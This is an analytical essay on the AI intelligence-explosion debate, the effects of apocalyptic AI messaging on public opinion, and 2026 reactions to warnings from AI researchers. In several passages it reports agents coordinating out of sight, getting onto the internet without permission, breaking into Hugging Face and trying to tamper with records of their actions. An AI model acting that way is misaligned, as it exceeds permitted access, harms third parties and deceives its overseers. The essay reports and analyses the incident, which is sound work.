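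Both groups stress how poor the data are, as does a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The study of compute bottlenecks proposes randomised trials, such as giving teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. AI companies could help sooner by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which outsiders need to know to estimate *r* properly.

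Fisher and Severini would say that better data will not end the argument, because disagreements about transformative AI stem from disagreements about how technology changes over the long run. They are partly right, since anyone who holds *r* constant through a millionfold improvement is making a judgement about history that no present measurement can check. But it is an ordinary factual question whether doubling times are getting shorter now at a company whose staff and chips are known.

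### What the measurements show

Thorstad argued in 2024 that computing power had grown exponentially while performance on almost any task had grown only linearly, as chess ratings had. He invited believers in the singularity to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had.

The best-known candidate since then is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in its report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

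An exponential curve is a weaker answer to Thorstad than it seems, because the shape of a curve depends on the units. Chalmers noted that rescaling a measure of intelligence, for example by taking logarithms, can make an explosion disappear. In chess, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line describes odds that grow exponentially. Thorstad's linear trend and METR's exponential one may therefore not differ much in substance. But the date on which an AI system first completes a month-long research project on its own does not depend on the units. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that put the automation of projects lasting months at around the middle of 2028, a prediction people will be able to check.

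The doubling time has been getting shorter. In April 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of it from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so could the many additional chips AI companies were buying, and whether a loop is self-sustaining depends on what would happen without those extra chips. METR's trend is strong evidence that AI is quickly getting better at well-defined software work, but the trend alone is not enough to determine how much of the improvement is due to AI.

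The horizon is also set at a 50 per cent success rate, which is too unreliable for much real work. Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that a fully automated programmer would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and in April he reduced this to one year. At METR's current rate, the horizon would triple in less than six months, so this change matters much less than whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to research without them. METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but it concedes in its paper's title that the evidence is getting harder to collect.

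Choosing which experiments to run is a good example of such work, which many people expected to remain a human speciality. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

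Better judgement in AI systems would ease two of the supposed bottlenecks. If chips are scarce, a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from the same computing power. If AI's lack of "taste" was going to keep humans involved in research, it may not do so for long. But doing better than experts in some situations falls far short of running a research programme.

None of these tests shows whether AI research as a whole has sped up, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can do well on them without making people more productive at work. They describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, whereas an intelligence explosion would be a sharp break from that trend. METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic, which influenced the *AI 2027* forecasters, may be a sign of such a break, though the low end of its range would mean that progress there has hardly changed.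 AI could also be helping research a good deal while progress stays steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. But if a research team spends 40 per cent of its time coding, and AI makes four-fifths of that work instantaneous, the team saves 32 per cent of its time and works only about 1.5 times as fast. It gains less if its experiments were already waiting for chips. A more informative figure from Anthropic is the proportion of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

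### S-curves and normal technology

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled one of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil plotted, but he expects progress to slow. In a chapter of Eden and colleagues' 2012 collection, he argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, rising almost exponentially at first and then levelling off as it nears a ceiling. Thorstad cites him to support his own warning that rapid growth usually slows, and gives world population as an example.

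The standard S-curve is the logistic, in which a quantity *x* with a ceiling *L* grows at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*L*)

When *x* is small, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is almost exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is only 10 per cent lower than at the start. Suppose AI time horizons were on such a curve, with a ceiling of 270 hours (about seven working weeks) and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months. At 27 hours, the doubling time would have risen only to 4 months, a change METR could easily miss within its measurement error. At half the ceiling, it would be over seven months, and the slowdown would be obvious.

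The present trend cannot rule out a nearby ceiling on AI progress. It does count against the idea that AI has already passed the bend in an S-curve, since doubling times would then be growing and they have been shrinking. Kurzweil expects another technology to take over before a ceiling matters, but neither he nor Modis can predict the new technology's arrival from a graph of the current one. Modis's view can be tested only once someone names a ceiling, or at least a date by which growth should have slowed.

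In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that people can keep control of AI as they have of other tools, and that its effects will arrive over decades. That is what they mean by "normal", a word they also apply to technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from adopting those products, which is much slower. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electric power. Hospitals, banks and courts will likewise have to reorganise their work, and where mistakes are dangerous they will have good reason to go slowly.

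| View | AI software, with chips and staff fixed | The wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Doublings get shorter | Rapid change, if AI's other abilities keep up |
| S-curve | Doublings get longer near a ceiling | Growth levels off |
| Normal technology | Fast progress is possible | Change over decades, as people adopt AI |

METR's results are therefore less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than for Modis. Time horizons could go on doubling every few months while most workplaces changed slowly. Evidence against their view would have to come from adoption, and some exists, at least for programming. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that programmers take up new tools unusually fast, that they can test code before relying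 on it, and that revenue is not productivity. These are fair points, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if cautious industries such as medicine began to adopt AI at a similar speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest inside the AI companies. The feedback loop requires only that AI laboratories adopt the systems they build. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. It doesn't have to reorganise an institution such as a hospital, and it has few regulators to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AI research sped up out of public view, and anyone who watched only the economy would learn of it late.

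The conflict with MacAskill and Moorhouse is more direct, because a century's progress in a decade would require factories, clinical trials and supply chains to speed up too. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI far better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments take time and specialised materials need suppliers. Advocates of an explosion and advocates of normality therefore disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

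### What fast growth would leave open

If a company showed that its AI software was improving faster and faster with no new chips or staff, that would establish the growth claim for AI research, but it would not show that AI was improving as fast at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and they allow that the narrow ones might improve rapidly without the broad ones. Chalmers had raised the same possibility when he asked which other abilities would improve along with programming. He found it plausible that the ability to do science would, but was much less sure about wisdom or happiness.

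Even if every ability rose together, the result could be good or bad. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Whether faster research made the world safer would depend on who used it, the order of the discoveries and how well governments had prepared. The value of *r* doesn't measure any of these factors, and it doesn't cover Kurzweil's claim about the destiny of the universe either.

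According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in mood than on technical matters, and that he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed". He undersells his case, because there is also evidence about outcomes, and it gives reason to worry about control however fast AI progresses. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

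## What apocalyptic wording does to public opinion

News that AI agents have broken into another company is alarming however a reporter words it, so it is hard to tell how much of the public's fear of AI comes from apocalyptic language and how much from events. The language might get people's attention, convince them that a catastrophe is possible, make them care less about AI's other harms, or make them more willing to act. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a reader who becomes certain that humanity is doomed may see no point in writing to a politician.

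*Nature*'s editors objected to talk of doomsday in 2023 out of concern for AI's other harms. Campaigners care more about whether such talk moves people to act, because they need signatures and votes. Researchers have tested fairly well how apocalyptic wording affects belief and concern for other harms, but they know much less about how it affects attention and action.

### Headlines about extinction

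The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, who found that doomsday stories do not distract people from present harms, ran their three online experiments on 1 February, 21 May and 13 June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, committing to a total of 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not pick new ones afterwards to suit the results.

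Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how significant each outcome would be if it happened.

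The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The P-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a change that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
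| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
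| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

On the five-point scale, the headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, or 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3 per cent of the range and may have been chance. The effect is real but modest, and it concerns what people think AI could do. The question was also loosely worded. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that "capability" might cover both how likely a disaster was and how bad it would be, so they later asked about likelihood and impact separately.

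Most ratings of present harms rose slightly after people read about extinction, whereas they should have fallen if the reading had made people forget those harms. The exception was in Study 2, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger Study 3, this rating rose. A simple average of the two changes is a fall of about 0.16 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change with this many participants.

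The survey question may also explain the fall in Study 2, because participants were judging how significant a harm would be if it occurred. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may consider biased hiring software less significant without worrying about it any less. Participants who had read about extinction also thought immediate harms slightly more likely, though that change could easily be due to chance.

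These experiments are good evidence that such stories do not distract individual readers, at least in the first few minutes. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and governments, because it is harder for a legislature to find time for two bills than for a person to worry about two dangers. Still, there is little sign of a simple trade-off there either. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, issued five months after the statement on extinction risk from AI, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more catastrophic dangers.

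### What people say would make them act

Hoes and Gilardi's measures included a petition for responsible AI development, but the results in their article are about beliefs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked about action directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

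The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second-last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

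This method is useful to a campaigner who has to choose one message. But respondents had to reject a message every time, so some theme would have come last even if all six were persuasive. A warning about extinction might be quite effective and still lose to a message about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no control group, so their results can't show whether such a warning makes people more likely to act than no message at all.

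Three messages are a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One mental health message, which described AI as a good therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, which was about zero without it. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way. People are also not always good judges of what will move them. In the team's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

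The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in the answer. Seismic wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in earlier research. But the authors also take extinction seriously. They write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they are at least conceding that what persuaded them does not persuade most people.

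### Three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite terror management theory to explain why people avoid the subject of death. Diane Proudfoot used the same theory to explain why people are attracted to the singularity. The two uses are compatible, since the singularity offers an escape from death and extinction does not. But a theory that explains both attraction and avoidance needs more support than either example gives it. If people defended themselves by rejecting frightening messages, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines should have lowered belief in catastrophe, but they raised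 it. Trippenbach and colleagues' best example of a story that did catch on is also about death. They found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to a chatbot before taking his own life. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

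Underestimating exponential growth is a well-documented error. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. Someone who expects it to rise by the same *amount* every 3.6 months would predict less than an eightfold increase. That error could easily make a scenario such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic. But it would also lead people to underestimate the threat to their jobs, and jobs were the strongest theme, so it doesn't explain the ranking.

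The lack of personal experience fits the ranking much better. Most people have had a job and many have children, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion even though hardly any of its viewers had seen an atomic explosion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone knew about Hiroshima, and that many people at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people have seen AI systems get out of control on a small scale.

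### The polls of autumn 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. Ten months later such concern was common in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 per cent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC the same month, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

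In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that used different questions and found that more people were negative than positive about AI in every one. Roser left out online panels that anyone can join, because they can give absurd results. In one such poll, 20 per cent of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the figure was 3 per cent in a properly recruited panel. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through a website that anyone can join. This matters less for an experiment, where random assignment makes the groups comparable, than for an estimate of how many people hold an opinion.

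The number of people who say they fear extinction depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, and 73 per cent were concerned. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 per cent were concerned in March 2026 that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said yes when pollsters for the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct. The dates and samples also differ, but it is unsurprising that fewer people accept a stronger claim. Quinnipiac's figure measures concern about a possible threat, so reporting it as "three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill everyone" would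 be badly wrong.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Roser reports that concern outnumbered excitement by about two to one in 2021, when Pew introduced the question slightly differently, and by more than five to one (52 to 9 per cent) in June 2026. Concern that AI might end humanity has also risen among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026. Among conservatives, it was 45 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2026.

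Politics is a more likely cause of that difference than apocalyptic language, since liberals and conservatives had both been hearing about doomsday since at least 2023 and only liberals became more worried. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) explain in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a story for AP, that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Conservatives who trust him have a reason to be less alarmed, and liberals who don't trust him may be more alarmed.

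The warnings now have different sources too. Ortutay and Sanders describe loss of control over AI as "once the stuff of science fiction" and report that even the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. The Quinnipiac University Poll mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link young people's growing concern to the fear of losing jobs. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that people respond to dangers they can connect with something familiar. But polls cannot separate these causes, which all changed at about the same time. There is also reason not to attribute too much to the summer's alarms, since the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September.

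Fear of extinction has grown without displacing other fears. When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. In YouGov's March survey, twice as many people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation as about it ending the human race. Hoes and Gilardi also found in 2024 that participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential disasters than immediate harms. If doomsday stories had distracted the public on a large scale, two more years of them should have changed this ranking.

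### Believing without acting

A Quinnipiac poll found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. But people can tell a pollster they support regulation without letting it affect their vote, and politicians pay more attention to the issues that decide votes.

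In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-seven per cent thought extinction likely, and Jain reports that 25 per cent of all voters thought so but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. So about 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but belief in the danger seems to have made very little difference to voters' political priorities. Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives.

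That poll was taken before the summer's warnings about rogue agents, and AI may matter more to voters now. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Data centres are a concrete, local AI issue, so their prominence supports the view that familiar harms mobilise people more easily than the threat of extinction does.

The same gap exists with climate change. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed to a survey in which more than half of young people thought humanity was doomed, and observed that Europe's green parties had seen no great surge in support. Some people read this as fatalism, but the respondents may not have meant their answer very seriously. Experiments can help distinguish between these explanations.

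### Dire messages about the climate

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such experiment, which compared 11 ways of encouraging people to care about climate change. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group that read a literary passage. One group read gloomy material meant to produce negative emotions. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media.

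The researchers also measured effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished. Because the work is dull, doing it is a better test of commitment than stating an opinion.

The gloomy material increased sharing by 12.1 per cent, the most of the 11 methods, and it did so even among people who generally did not believe in climate change. But it was one of the worst methods for prompting action, since it appeared to reduce tree planting and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low or moderate.

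The fall in tree planting may reflect impatience rather than fatalism, because the methods that reduced it also took the longest. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some of the negative effects remained after they adjusted for time, but they call this analysis exploratory. The loss of policy support among doubters is better evidence of a backlash, though it is hard to say whether those people were rejecting the danger or what felt like an attempt to frighten them.

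A second experiment came closer to isolating a single alarming word. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gave some of its 10,527 participants the usual message that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real. Others read a version which added that scientists agree it is a *crisis*. The usual message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by almost half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but barely increased worry and did not directly raise support for public action. The stronger version worked equally well and had no added value. So the alarming word did no harm, but it did no good either. (It also added a claim about what scientists believe, so this was not purely a change of wording.)

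These results apply to AI only in part. Average belief in climate change across the 63 countries was about 86 per cent, which left little room for any message to raise it, while opinions about AI are newer and probably easier to change. People also know what they can do individually about the climate, such as eat less meat, but there is no obvious equivalent for superintelligence, which might make fatalism about AI more common. The gloomy climate material described harms that have already begun, whereas readers warned about extinction by AI have to accept that something unprecedented could happen.

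The backlash among doubters is the result most likely to carry over to AI, because it depends on how people respond to a message they already distrust. If it does, doomsday language would persuade people who are already inclined to worry and put off the rest. That would fit the widening gap between American liberals and conservatives, but politics alone could have produced the gap. The safest lesson to carry over is that campaigners may be wrong to measure success by shares and headlines, since these may rise as action falls.

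### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied religious or "singularity" wording about AI while keeping the claim the same. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject and kept the style constant, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers. Neither study shows whether people would react differently to a forecast if its author called the predicted event a singularity, a day of judgment or an acceleration in research.

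The study design closest to a test of apocalyptic wording is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answer questions about AI, read a briefing, and answer again. Some briefings describe an AI system in human terms and others don't, so the researchers can attribute a difference to the language. The same design could be used to test religious terms. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at a Harvard book talk, so it measures the combined effect of the speakers, the arguments and the discussion. It notes that comparatively little work has examined how audiences revise their beliefs about existential risk.

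In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study from outside the debate over AI risk, people rated the credibility of vague, spiritual-sounding statements on a seven-point scale. The same statements averaged 4.34 when attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when attributed to a spiritual leader. AI language models mostly preferred the spiritual leader, but switched to the scientist when the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, although the new versions were just as empty. Vocabulary alone can therefore change how a language model judges credibility, and it would be worth finding out whether it also changes how people do.

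An experiment on apocalyptic wording would need to vary the speaker as well as the words, because warnings about AI often combine a scientist's authority with religious language. Four groups could read the same forecast, with the same date and probability of disaster. Two groups would read it attributed to a computer scientist, one in plain terms and the other in religious terms, and the other two would read the same two versions attributed to a religious leader.

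This would not be an expensive study. Two groups of *n* people each have about an 80 per cent chance of revealing a difference *d* when

*n* ≈ 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. If *s* is 1 on a five-point scale, detecting a difference of a quarter of a point, the size of Hoes and Gilardi's main effect, takes about 256 people per group. An effect half that size would take about 1,000, so four groups would need some 4,000 people, fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

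The experimenter should also ask participants about religion. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, found that spirituality was one of only two characteristics noticeably related to worry about AI, although its full model explained just 8 per cent of the differences between people. Religious wording might attract spiritual readers and repel others, in which case an average across everyone would show no effect. After reading the forecast, participants could choose whether to share it, then rate the risk and several other harms, and finally decide whether to spend ten minutes writing to a representative.

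## Accusations of cult and hype, and the defence of alarm

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because, he wrote on X, it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

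The three men made slightly different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe about the years up to 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for the years up to 2036. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over those ten years comes to only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hinton said only that the figure was within reason. He had earlier put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, so his agreement was not new evidence for the figure.

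Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views. Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and drew 6.1 million, while Mrinank Sharma drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the audience had changed more than the argument, because most Americans had turned against data centres since the spring. He also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 115 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

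### Answering the speaker

Many commentators responded by describing what sort of people these were. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compares Coxon with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, President Carter and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Ehrlich predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years, and Carter warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s.

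This is the argument from failed prophecies again, and it is only as good as its examples. Ehrlich made a plain prediction, which failed badly. Carter described what would happen *if* oil consumption kept growing by 5 per cent a year. Thunberg was passing on a report of a scientist's warning, and the five years she mentioned were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction. The editorial's opening quotation similarly presents Coxon's report of what AI developers believe as his own statement, although the editorial quotes him properly further down.

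The historian Nils Gilman used the resignation to introduce a podcast with Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes–Garreau claim. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) reports that Kelly finds some merit in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", because people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with nothing in between. Gilman draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring about the last judgment within history. Gilman sees a "small caste of initiates" in Silicon Valley trying to do the same with technology.

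Kelly's complaint does not fit Hubinger very well, since an estimate a little above 10 per cent leaves almost 90 per cent for outcomes other than extinction. Kelly's one objection to the claim itself is that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. That is a good objection to reading a date off a graph, but Hubinger's stated reason was that his company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and the shape of a curve has no bearing on that.

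The science writer Philip Ball came closer to the claim. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and asks what a better interviewer would have asked. When CNN asked how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and Ball fairly objects that anyone could have given that example without inside knowledge. He also complains, again fairly, that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

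Ball then repeats the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of the break-in. She says OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and they could have switched the system off at any time had they been paying attention. She is right to blame the company, but her account is less reassuring about control, because there were about 1,200 agents to monitor and nobody was monitoring them.

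Three weeks later Ball had largely moved on from the claim. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", and finds it odd that a junior researcher set off the debate. Hinton is a senior researcher, but Ball had already objected that Hinton's remarks on consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. According to the standfirst of Ball's first article, working in the industry makes people less reliable. Together, these objections would rule out almost anyone who gives a warning, so readers can't use them to tell a sound warning from an unsound one.

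People who believed the warning relied just as heavily on who was giving it. Senator Bernie Sanders said you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts say such things. Axios conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen unreleased models.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the speakers as would-be prophets of "a new Messianic age", but he also answers their argument. His title is unfair, since Hubinger was warning of a danger and threatened nobody. Newport points out that the agents that misbehaved over the summer had hacking tools, few guardrails and days of unsupervised running time. Ordinary coding agents do not, and OpenAI found no high-severity incidents in tens of millions of records of their work. Newport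 concludes that companies could stop developing the dangerous kind with almost no loss of revenue. His argument can be checked, but its weak point is that it assumes the two kinds will stay separate, when customers will pay for agents that can work for days without supervision.

### The charge of cultishness

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) gave this charge its best-known form in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

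1. People who warn that AI will kill everyone cannot say what would falsify their hypothesis.
2. They hold it with extreme conviction anyway, and some already call for violence.
3. People who think like this belong to what he calls "apocalypse cults".
4. So their alarm is not evidence of danger.

To support the third step, a critic would need to show that members punish doubt, cut themselves off from outsiders and keep their beliefs whatever happens. There is some evidence of this. Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's Basilisk, and Karnofsky took his main advice from a circle of friends. Prosecutors have linked members of one small breakaway group, known as the Zizians, to several killings. The charge about violence is weaker if it refers to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, because the policy it proposed, though extreme, was for governments to enforce an international treaty banning advanced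 AI, by bombing data centres if necessary.

The best reply is that most of the people concerned do not behave like this. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates in both directions and published what they got wrong. Hubinger publicly contradicted his employer's interests, and Hinton changed his mind late in a long career. Andreessen's question about falsification was a good one, and it has better answers now than in 2023. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI can say what should happen first, such as AI systems evading restrictions and hiding what they have done. Andreessen made his own prediction, that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology", and events in the summer of 2026 counted against it.

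People also adapt the label to whatever they already think. The journalist John Horgan was the token sceptic at the Singularity Summit in 2008 and treated the "Singularity cult" as a joke. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) says it now frightens him, because some of the world's richest men believe in it and have influence with a president. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* makes a similar comparison about Andreessen's own side, describing the backlash against the AI-risk "cult" as "turning into its own religion of the engineers".

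### The charge of ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices, they say, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power as a result, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

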